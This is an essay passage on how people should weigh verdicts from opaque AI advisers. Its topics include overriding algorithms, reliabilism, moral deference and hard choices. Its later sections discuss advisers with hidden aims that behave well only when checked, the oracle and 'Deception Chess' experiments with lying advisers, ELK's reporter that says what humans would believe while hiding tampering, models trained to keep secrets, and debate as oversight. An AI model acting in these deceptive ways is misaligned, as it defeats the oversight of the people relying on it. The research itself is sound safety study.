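A move can be evidence about a game even when everyone knows the rules. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains this for chess. The rules determine which games are possible, but there are far too many for any player to see them all. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker player learns that he has missed something, and he should change his expectations about the result. This is also why he can be confident that the stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves. The inference assumes that the stronger player is trying to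 win, and an adviser's aims may be less obvious.

An advisee's sense that a verdict is absurd can justify rejecting it. In Elga's example, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and get shares of $28 and $280. The friend who gets $28 is right to trust her own answer, because even before doing the sum she would have expected an answer that looked so absurd to be wrong. To decide how much weight to give her sense of absurdity when the adviser is an AI, the advisee can ask how many of its earlier verdicts that struck her as absurd turned out to be right. A professional who has trained with the Go program KataGo for years has seen many such verdicts succeed, whereas the commentators in 2016 had not.

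### The broken leg

A doctor often knows things that her adviser doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula.

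This formula has only three terms, so anyone can see that it leaves out broken legs, but the neurologist can't see what her adviser leaves out. It may have inferred the skipped tablets from prescriptions that the patient collected late. If so, she counts the same fact twice when she marks B down for the tablets. Lange (2025) warns of the opposite mistake in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, where users may assume that such a successful system has already taken their reasons into account when it hasn't.

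Most of the evidence on people who compete with formulas is discouraging. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that at most 5 percent of 136 studies favoured the clinician over statistical methods. In many of the other studies, the two did about equally well. But these studies mostly compared people with formulas, whereas the neurologist wants to know what happens if she usually follows the adviser and occasionally overrules it.

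### How well people override

To gain by overruling a good adviser, a person must be good at spotting its mistakes. Of the 230 patients for whom the adviser recommends B against the neurologist's view, it is right for 190 and wrong for 40. If she always follows it, she is right for 95 percent of all 1,000 patients. To do better, she has to reject more of the 40 wrong recommendations than of the 190 right ones. If she rejects 20 of the wrong ones, for example, she can reject at most 19 of the right ones.

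*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who takes advice in this way:

*hr* + *h*(1 − *r*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*rT*.

Here *h* is the share of cases she would get right alone, and *r* is the adviser's reliability. *T* is how often she accepts its advice when it is right and she is wrong, and *F* is how often she accepts it when it is wrong and she is right. Suppose *h* is 0.8, *r* is 0.95, *T* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.4. She can tell good advice from bad to some extent. The advice raises her accuracy from 80 to 91.7 percent, but she would have reached 95 percent by always following it.

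Much of the evidence about real overrides comes from American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Many of these judges receive a computed estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and notes that judges often detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. But a judge might do this because she is less willing than the algorithm's designers to risk another crime, not because she predicts badly.

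*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these explanations by comparing each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The study therefore uses the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter ones would have behaved.

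In the city studied, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. But the remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and they seem to have succeeded by using information it lacked. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

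So some people do recognise broken legs, but most see them where there are none. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. They also review the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them about 70 percent of the time, but made no fewer errors about reoffending than judges who did not see them. The tool seems to have been too harsh, since *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that judges' decisions were better than its recommendations unless a crime or missed court date counts as much worse than unnecessary harshness.

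These tools are much weaker than the advisers that matter most here. In one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where a coin toss scores 0.5. Most are also simple formulas, so a judge can often find out which facts they leave out. A stronger adviser makes fewer mistakes, and opacity makes them harder to recognise. Overrides of a strong, opaque adviser will therefore probably do worse unless the advisee has important information of her own.

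Someone who overrides an AI system may not notice that her overrides are failing. A judge who detains a man against the system's advice, for example, never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble. Elga describes a related problem, in which two people who are equally good at judging horse races disagree about a series of results that neither can check. If one of them assumes each time that she is probably right, she will become convinced that she is the better judge, though she has learned only that they disagree. A doctor who counts every disagreement with the system as the system's mistake will lose faith in it in the same way.

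The adviser's confidence may not show her when to intervene either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions on subjects from science to detecting deception to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Choosing between their answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from the model's 68.9 percent to 69.3 percent, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

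Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, when it was unsure of a question. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct answers, and they did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. The participants were not specialists, so a neurologist might catch more errors in her own field.

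### Asking what would change the verdict

The neurologist can test whether the adviser has counted the skipped tablets by adding them to the record and running it again. This gives her the conditional opinion that Elga's guru rule requires. If the adviser's probability for B falls from 95 to 30 percent, it had not fully counted the tablets, and she can use the new figure. If the probability stays at 95 percent, the adviser had probably allowed for them already or they make no difference, and she has no reason to mark B down. She should first check that the system doesn't ignore such entries, for example by trying one on a patient for whom it plainly ought to matter. Lange, who thinks AI verdicts should add to a user's own reasons without replacing them, also suggests asking for an updated assessment when the user has evidence that the AI may have missed.

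She can also ask the adviser about hypothetical cases. Suppose she changes the patient's raised liver value to a normal one, and the adviser recommends the first drug instead. She now knows that its verdict depends on the liver test, so she knows to repeat that test, and she has some reason not to assume that a similar patient with a healthy liver should switch too. She still doesn't know why the adviser gives the liver so much weight, but she has learned part of what she would have learned from usable reasons.

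She should change the record and run the system again, not just ask the adviser what it would have done. A language model's answer to that question may not match what it would do, whereas a second run shows what it recommends for the altered record. A new session is also better, because in the same session the model may be biased toward its first answer.

A doctor who tests an AI adviser by removing one fact at a time from a patient's record can be misled. If a raised liver value and a clash with another medicine would each be enough for the adviser to recommend switching drugs, removing either one leaves the recommendation unchanged, and she may conclude that neither matters. She would have to remove both at once to see their effect. A record with 30 yes-or-no facts has 435 pairs to try and more than a billion possible combinations. Some of these combinations describe patients who could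 hardly exist, and nobody has measured the adviser's reliability on those.

Some of what she knows can't be entered in a record. Perhaps the man looked frightened when she mentioned the second drug, and she suspects he would never take it. If the adviser gives B a 95 percent chance, the odds are 19 to 1. If she thinks such a look is four times as common among patients who would do better on A, she should divide the odds by four, which lowers the chance to 83 percent. The adviser had no access to his expression, so she is less likely to be counting the same evidence twice. But the factor of four is her own guess, much like the weight that the less successful judges gave to an address in another state.

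## Whether reliability is reason enough to follow

Under Bayes's rule, an adviser's reliability is a reason to believe its verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reason enough when nobody can say why the verdict is right. Suppose the hospital has tested the neurologist's adviser thoroughly and found it right in 95 percent of cases like hers. Some philosophers think she may rely on it much as she relies on a thermometer. Others think she still lacks something, such as knowledge, a person to trust, or an understanding of the reasons.

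### Computational reliabilism

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed it, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't have to know how the machine works.

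Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can survey all the steps of a large simulation, so the reasons to believe its results have to come from outside it. Researchers can check whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match measurements, whether different models agree, and how well similar methods have worked in the past. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself.

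Goldman holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable. On this view, a hospital that happened to buy an excellent adviser without testing it would be justified in believing its verdicts. Durán and Formanek say researchers must also justify the methods they used to establish reliability, since a simulation that starts from random positions, for example, is no more reliable than the program that generates the random numbers. They admit they cannot say where this chain of justifications ends. But every justification has to stop somewhere, and even the people who ran several checkers on the Riemann proof took their hardware on trust.

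Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that high accuracy in a test may not be reason enough to follow a system. His example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where a coin toss scores 0.5. Durán argues that this did not justify believing its verdicts, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no body of knowledge connects it to the shape of a face. He therefore also wants evidence that a system fits established science and has survived debate and replication by other researchers.

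A reliabilist could reject the face classifier without appealing to established science. If the photos of criminals came from different sources than the others, for instance, the network may have learned to tell the sources apart, and its score would not show how reliable it is on new faces. Durán also doubts that the classifier would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos. Questioning its reliability may be the better objection, because requiring verdicts to fit established knowledge counts against the very ones that make a superhuman adviser worth having. Move 37, for example, fitted badly with what experts believed about Go in 2016. Durán says that no single kind of evidence is decisive, but he gives no rule for weighing one kind against another.

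According to computational reliabilism, the neurologist should ask the hospital how the adviser performed in tests, not what its reasons were. If the tests were sound and covered patients like hers, she is justified in believing the verdict.

### Drugs that nobody understands

Doctors already rely on some treatments that they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise patients' moods although its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London uses this precedent to defend opaque AI, and adds that explanations in medicine have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they thought that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed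 that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer, and more of them died, than in the control group.

London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing should count for more than explanation. He thinks it would have been a mistake to decide who needed intensive care using the model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, because nobody had tested it for that task. He does not fault the model itself. He wants regulators to limit an AI system to the tasks it has been shown to do well in tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The neurologist could then follow her adviser when choosing between the two drugs, if trials had covered that choice, but not when deciding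 whether the man is fit to drive.

Lithium is an imperfect comparison because a doctor knows why she is prescribing it, even though she may not know how it steadies her patient's mood. Trials showed that it helped people with his condition, and she can look up how old they were and how many improved. She also knows that the kidneys remove lithium from the body, so she can see that a patient with failing kidneys is an exception. A trial of an opaque AI adviser could show that patients do better when doctors follow its advice, but she would not know which facts about her patient led to its recommendation.

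London answers that doctors constantly go beyond the trials, because their patients are often older or sicker than the participants, and that the judgment doctors use is often just as hard to inspect. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because lithium is one treatment tested on many people, whereas an adviser may recommend something different for each patient. A trial of the adviser gives the neurologist good reason to follow it as a general practice, but much less assurance about a patient who is unusual in a way she can't identify.

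### Nobody to trust

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists need trust as well as reliability. They constantly use results from other fields that they lack the training to check. They trust the colleagues who produced these results to have worked honestly and carefully, and can hold them to account if they have not. Koskinen uses the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. For example, someone who crosses a bridge relies on the bridge but trusts its engineers.

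Ordinary instruments fit this picture because somebody understands them and can answer for them. Koskinen argues that no one understands an essentially opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for it, including responsibility for value judgments. For example, a system that reads scans has to trade missed tumours against false alarms, and its training may set that balance in a way nobody chose.

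Koskinen concludes that the usual account of how scientists can responsibly depend on one another does not cover such systems, though she doesn't tell scientists to stop using them. Someone advised by a system who agreed with her would look for a person who could vouch for the system's verdict. If they found no one, they would probably treat the verdict as a lead to investigate, not as an established result.

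Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers the counterexample of AlphaFold2, a program also from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on it because testing has established its reliability. They need to trust the people who did the tests, but not anyone who understands the network. In a 2020 competition, for example, the organisers gave teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. A biologist who trusts the organisers can accept the result without trusting DeepMind. By the same reasoning, the neurologist should ask who tested her adviser and whether they did it properly.

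Others have replied to Koskinen's argument or viewed opaque systems more favorably. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can be responsible for what their systems do with information even if they cannot follow the process, and that all empirical science carries some risk of drawing the wrong conclusion. Zakharova argues that the principles AlphaFold has implicitly learned count as scientific knowledge, despite being opaque to people, because they play the right part in the collective work of science.

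Ortmann's answer works well for proteins, where a measurement can show whether the program was right, but less well for value judgments. Before testers can report that the neurologist's adviser picks the better drug 95 percent of the time, someone has to decide how much drowsiness is worth enduring to prevent a seizure. The neurologist has to trust whoever made that decision, even if the score is high, because the score depends on it.

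### Being right without knowing

Someone who glances at a stopped clock at exactly the time it shows forms a true belief, but only by luck, so she does not know what time it is. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that doctors who use opaque AI can be in a similar position. In their example, a system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but such systems sometimes malfunction, and he cannot check whether this prediction is correct. From his perspective, he could easily be wrong even when the prediction is right. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that, with so much at stake, he does not know the patient's risk.

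That does not mean he should ignore the prediction. Jackson's doctor can rightly prescribe a drug that is 99.95 percent likely to be the cure, whether or not she counts as knowing that it is. Without the adviser, she would not know which drug was the cure either. Malfunctions matter to her, but the measured reliability already accounts for them if the tests ran long enough under ordinary conditions.

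A doctor who has only a favourable prediction, and not knowledge, should keep the follow-up appointments and tell the patient that the prediction could be wrong. Schmidt and colleagues also look for practical ways to improve doctors' position. For instance, a hospital could run the system every morning on old cases with known outcomes. This would reveal many malfunctions without explaining any of its predictions.

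### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

People who accept reliability as a reason to believe a verdict still disagree about what the advisee should do with her own reasons. According to *preemptionism*, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, she should set them aside and adopt the authority's view. The main argument is that someone who goes against a more reliable adviser because of her own view will usually do worse than if she had followed the adviser.

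Lange raises three objections to treating AI systems in this way. First, an adviser may have missed something the user knows, while its success and opacity make it seem infallible. Second, people can become dependent on a bad authority without noticing. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but an AI system can give a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. It may also influence what else its users read. Third, the user gives up her own reasons and gets none in return, so a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis no longer has reasons for it that she can examine.

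Preemptionists can fairly reply to the third objection that someone can set her reasons aside without forgetting them. The neurologist can write down her own view before she looks at the adviser's, follow the adviser, and return to her notes if a new test result arrives. The first two objections are harder to answer, because a user who has stopped weighing her own reasons may not notice when she should no longer follow the adviser.

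On Lange's alternative, the *total evidence view*, the verdict is one reason to weigh with the user's own. He would have her defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of these situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which researchers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
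- The user has evidence of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

This rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. When none of the four conditions applies, Lange's user adopts the verdict just as Zagzebski's would. Someone who really combined all her evidence would often be less confident, as the neurologist was when she was 83 percent sure of the second drug instead of 95 percent.

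She can apply the first three conditions without knowing the reasons for the advice. The hospital can publish which patients its tests covered, keep a record of errors and consult a second system, although two systems trained on the same records may make the same mistakes. The last condition is harder to apply because she has to guess what evidence the advice took into account, unless she can add her own evidence to the record and run the adviser again. It is also easy to abuse, since many of the judges who overrode the risk algorithm badly probably believed they had noticed something it didn't take into account.

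Lange concedes that few current systems deserve even this conditional deference. He requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close. Doctors could therefore follow his view if their hospital does much of the checking, but a doctor alone with an opaque system could hardly do so.

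### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than people

Human experts often cannot explain their judgments either. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is getting worse before she can say why, and London points out that people can justify almost any decision afterwards without revealing what led to it. If doctors may act on the nurse's judgment, it seems inconsistent to reject an AI system with an equally good record only because it gives no reasons.

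In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) thinks the best model for using some opaque AI systems is a layperson consulting a specialist. Most people could not understand the specialist's reasoning, yet they act reasonably and ethically when they defer to her. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to bureaucracies, which are also opaque. States have responded to that opacity by building institutions that audit officials' work and control its quality.

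There are good reasons to test AI systems more strictly than people. A driving examiner can learn a lot about a learner in forty minutes because she knows from experience what kinds of mistakes human drivers make. She would learn much less from forty minutes in a self-driving car, since its mistakes need not resemble a person's. Koskinen describes a small printed patch of coloured shapes that made image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. A radiologist who had passed her exams would not make that mistake. A fault in one AI system can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once.

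These are reasons to test more, not to demand explanations. AI systems are also easier to test, because a hospital can try one on thousands of cases in a day. In a review of the debate in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The specialist still has an advantage because, as Lange notes, her colleagues can partly reconstruct her reasoning. So Ross's comparison supports deferring to an opaque adviser only if tests and audits can take the place of her colleagues' checks.

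### Verdicts about right and wrong

Suppose the man with seizures drives a school bus. He begs the neurologist not to tell the licensing authority, because he would lose his job, and the law leaves the decision to her. The adviser recommends telling the authority and gives no reason. Its record is hard to measure, because no later event shows whether a moral judgment was right. But suppose that people who have thought carefully about such cases nearly always end up agreeing with it.

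In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills argued that someone who simply follows moral advice misses something important, even if the advice is right. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but believes a trustworthy friend who tells her it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. For Hills, moral understanding includes being able to explain the reasons in one's own words and to reach the right conclusion about a similar case, which is close to having usable reasons. Understanding matters because acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If the neurologist reports the man only because the adviser recommended it, she may do the right thing, but she is not doing it to protect the children on his bus.

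David Enoch replies that it can be wrong to put other people at risk for the sake of one's own understanding. He imagines someone who must help decide whether to go to war and knows that a friend has judged the morality of past wars better. If this person relies on his own judgment anyway, he makes it more likely that people will die in an unjust war. Paulina Sliwa, who also defends moral deference, points out that people often ask for moral advice when a decision is difficult or when they fear their own interests will bias them, and that there is nothing wrong with this. She also argues that someone can deserve credit for acting on moral knowledge without understanding the full explanation.

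Enoch's argument is convincing when other people bear the risk and the decision can't wait. The neurologist should not let the man drive children next week while she works out her views. But she will meet other patients with other jobs, and Hills is right that one correct answer will not prepare her for them. She can follow the verdict now and look for the reasons afterwards.

She probably has a better chance of finding the reasons than Lee had with move 37. If reporting the man is right because it keeps the children safe, someone can tell her so in a sentence. Moral reasons may sometimes be too complicated to explain that briefly, but if nobody can find any consideration in favour of a moral verdict, that is some evidence against it.

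### Choices without a right answer to report

An adviser can be reliable only about questions that have right answers. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) examines which decisions an AI system could settle if it had no biases and drew the correct conclusions from the existing data.

In what he calls an *easy choice*, the person's values already determine how the options rank, at least in principle. An AI system can help her find the best one faster and more accurately, as a good weather forecast helps her decide whether to take an umbrella. The choice between the two epilepsy drugs is easy in this sense if the patient knows how he weighs seizures against side effects, even if the medical question is difficult.

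In a *hard choice*, the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. Suppose neither career is better for a particular student. They are not exactly equal either, because if they were, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, and it doesn't. Chang thinks the student can give herself a new reason to choose one career by committing to it, for instance by deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health.

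Villiger argues that the student would gain no such reason by committing herself to whatever a chatbot recommended. He relies partly on the disputable claim that language models cannot produce reasons because they do not think, but his conclusion does not depend on it. If the careers are on a par, neither is the correct choice, so no adviser can have a record of choosing correctly in such cases. A chatbot could still mention a consideration that the student recognises as important and adopts as her own.

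An AI system may also misclassify a hard choice as an easy one. If someone commits herself to tennis when tennis and football are on a par, she will keep choosing tennis. A system that learns from her behaviour can't distinguish this commitment from a preference she had all along, so it may present the question as settled when she could still decide either way.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice *transformative* if it leads to an experience whose value a person can't know until she has had it. The experience may also change what she cares about. The standard example is having a child. The man with seizures might face such a choice about an operation to remove the part of his brain where they begin. The operation could free him from an illness he has organised his life around, but it could also damage his memory.

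Some bioethicists have proposed training a model on a patient's emails, posts and other personal data to predict which treatment he would want if he became unable to say. Such a model might also advise patients who can speak for themselves but are unsure. Villiger objects that the model would still have to generalise, usually from what similar people chose or valued, so its prediction would not rest on the patient's own values about the new experience.

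This objection seems too strong. Most medical forecasts rest on comparisons with other people, and if this one were accurate, the man would have little reason to ignore it because of its source. But its accuracy would be hard to establish. Villiger points out that people may mean different things when they rate an experience, so one person's 6 out of 7 may be another's 4.

His other argument would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose the man hates the thought of losing his sharp memory, but the adviser correctly predicts that a year after the operation he would hardly mind the loss and would be glad he had the operation. He still has to decide whether his present or future values should count for more. More data about him would not answer that question, and the adviser's success in choosing epilepsy drugs gives him no reason to accept its answer.

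## Overseeing an adviser whose aims are uncertain

The neurologist has so far assumed that her adviser tries to name the better drug and sometimes fails, but it might have another aim. A developer with a stake in the second drug could have built in a preference for it, or training might have taught the system to please the people who graded its answers rather than to help patients.

An adviser like this could give good advice where someone is likely to check it and bad advice elsewhere. Suppose a case comes up in which nobody will check the advice the neurologist gets. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her adviser behaves this way, and then reads that it did superbly in 10,000 tested cases. She should still think the chance is 10 percent, because a well-meaning adviser and one that behaves only when checked would both have produced that record.

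More tests help if the adviser can't tell which cases they cover. If the adviser misleads doctors in a tenth of cases and the hospital secretly reviews 50 at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the misleading cases is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But reviewers need to be able to establish the right answer, and they often can't when the choice is between two drugs.

In the earlier two-drug example, the neurologist was 80 percent sure of the first drug (A), and an adviser that was right 95 percent of the time recommended the second (B). Suppose now that the 95 percent holds only when the adviser is well-meaning. There is a 10 percent chance that it is misleading her on this question, in which case it names the worse drug. Its effective reliability is

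0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855.

This is still above 0.8, so she should switch if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. But the probability that B is better has dropped from 83 percent to about 60 percent.

If *m* is the chance that the adviser is misleading her, its effective reliability is 0.95(1 − *m*). This falls below 0.8 when *m* exceeds 1 − 0.8/0.95, or about 16 percent, and she should then keep the man on A. If she had been 90 percent sure of A, a chance of just over 5 percent would have been enough reason to keep him on it.

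She can do better if she knows which way the adviser would mislead her. Suppose her only worry is that it might recommend B whichever drug is better. A recommendation of A is then as strong evidence as it would be from an adviser she knew to be well-meaning, because an adviser biased towards B would never recommend A. A well-meaning adviser recommends A 19 times as often when A is better as when B is, and the possible bias towards B leaves that ratio unchanged.

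### Chess with a possible saboteur

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed studying this problem in chess. A player would receive advice from one of two oracles, programs far stronger than the player and the opponent. The friendly oracle's goal is for the player to win, and the hostile oracle's goal is for the player to lose. The player knows the odds of getting each oracle but not which one is giving the advice, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the advice is better than always following it.

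At first the player would also be a program, so that all sides could learn from millions of games. It would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed, so researchers could see whether the advice had changed its choice. They would look for the probability of the oracle being friendly below which the player ignores its advice altogether. A threshold of 40 percent would be worse for people who hope to use powerful AI advisers than a threshold of 20 percent. Hopeless positions would reveal little, since a player who is almost certain to lose may as well follow advice it has no reason to trust.

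The friendly oracle's job is difficult because the hostile one can say anything it says. Perfect play can also look foolish to people, so the friendly oracle may have to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong. In such a game, a friendly AlphaGo might have done better not to recommend move 37. The hostile oracle has to find moves that look good but fail later. If the player notices the flaw in time, the oracle is exposed, but if it recommends strong moves to gain trust, the player may win with them.

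In 2023, volunteers on the internet forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisers in place of the oracles, which Miller and colleagues had not built. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a weak player named Alex faced a somewhat stronger computer. He had three advisers who were stronger than the computer, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but he ended the game 70 percent confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

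The dishonest adviser had earned some of Alex's trust by accident. At move 21, the honest adviser wanted Alex to put his queen on d5. The dishonest one objected that the queen might get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot. He thought he was inventing the danger, but a chess program later showed that it was real, so his lie may have saved Alex from losing the game. Later in the game, the honest adviser proposed a pawn move that led to a simple win. The move aroused suspicion because it involved a sacrifice, and Alex played something else. Miller and colleagues had predicted that a friendly oracle would face this difficulty.

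Alex said he had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried to test the advisers. He avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. He was also lucky, because the adviser he trusted had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray him late, but his computer opponent's position collapsed before the adviser could do so.

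In the second game, a beginner called Max lost. He was short of time and followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to take a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. He lost his queen as a result. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture was lying, so he was better at spotting a liar than the player who won.

The organiser ran only two games, which is almost no evidence. The gap in skill was also small compared with the gap between a person and a superhuman program. In the first game even the advisers misread positions, far more often than a hostile chess engine would. The second game, which had stronger advisers and a weaker player, suggests how things might get worse as the gap widens. The advisers could rarely explain to Max what would happen more than a move or two ahead. They argued from general principles instead,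 and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions this way than the liars did.

### Saying what people would believe

Developers who try to train an adviser to be honest can reward only the answers that seem honest to them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might end with a thief taking the diamond and tampering with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place.

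To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have registered the tampering. So its builders add a second part, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give identical answers in the easy cases, so the training does not favour the translator. If people labelled some of those cases wrongly, the training favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. When the thief tampers with the camera, the translator reports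 that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

The neurologist's adviser could have the same fault. Suppose it has inferred from a pattern across several tests that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, and she asks whether the high liver value is this patient's. A direct translator would say no, but a human simulator would say yes, because a doctor reading the record would believe so. The simulator would have answered correctly in every case where the trainers knew about a mix-up.

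More cameras in the vault might help for a while, but the system would still be searching for plans that look good on camera, and with enough skill it might find one that looks good on all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the many stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without depending on what really happened.

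Such counterexamples show that a training method could fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, but experiments can test methods against a much less demanding standard. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained three families of language models to keep secrets, then tried to uncover the secrets by talking to the models or examining their internal workings. Several techniques made an auditor more successful. The researchers could tell when a technique had worked because they already knew the secrets. Nobody could check in the same way whether a technique had revealed what a superhuman adviser knows and people don't.

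### One adviser or two

The neurologist is a *weak judge*, a person or model that has to assess the work of a more capable system. Researchers have compared two ways of helping such a judge. In *consultancy*, one system argues for an answer and the judge can question that system. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers. Each gains by exposing the other's errors, so debate should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

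Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. When the researchers assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets. Judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read an article that the judges could not. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no benefit over answering alone.

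The researchers also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, as a real adviser does. Judges were about as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed the solution before a weaker model judged it. The judge was scored on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Compared with open consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models and had no effect for the other two.

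The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In one of the two failures, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in at least 67 percent of those reached without a critic but in no more than 31 percent of those reached with one. With the critic, the judge was summarising its opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The first criticism produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

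People seem to gain from debate too, but not enough to rely on it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, before and after hearing Claude Opus 4.5 argue. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The researchers had not planted any belief in the models in the table.

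| Judge | What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
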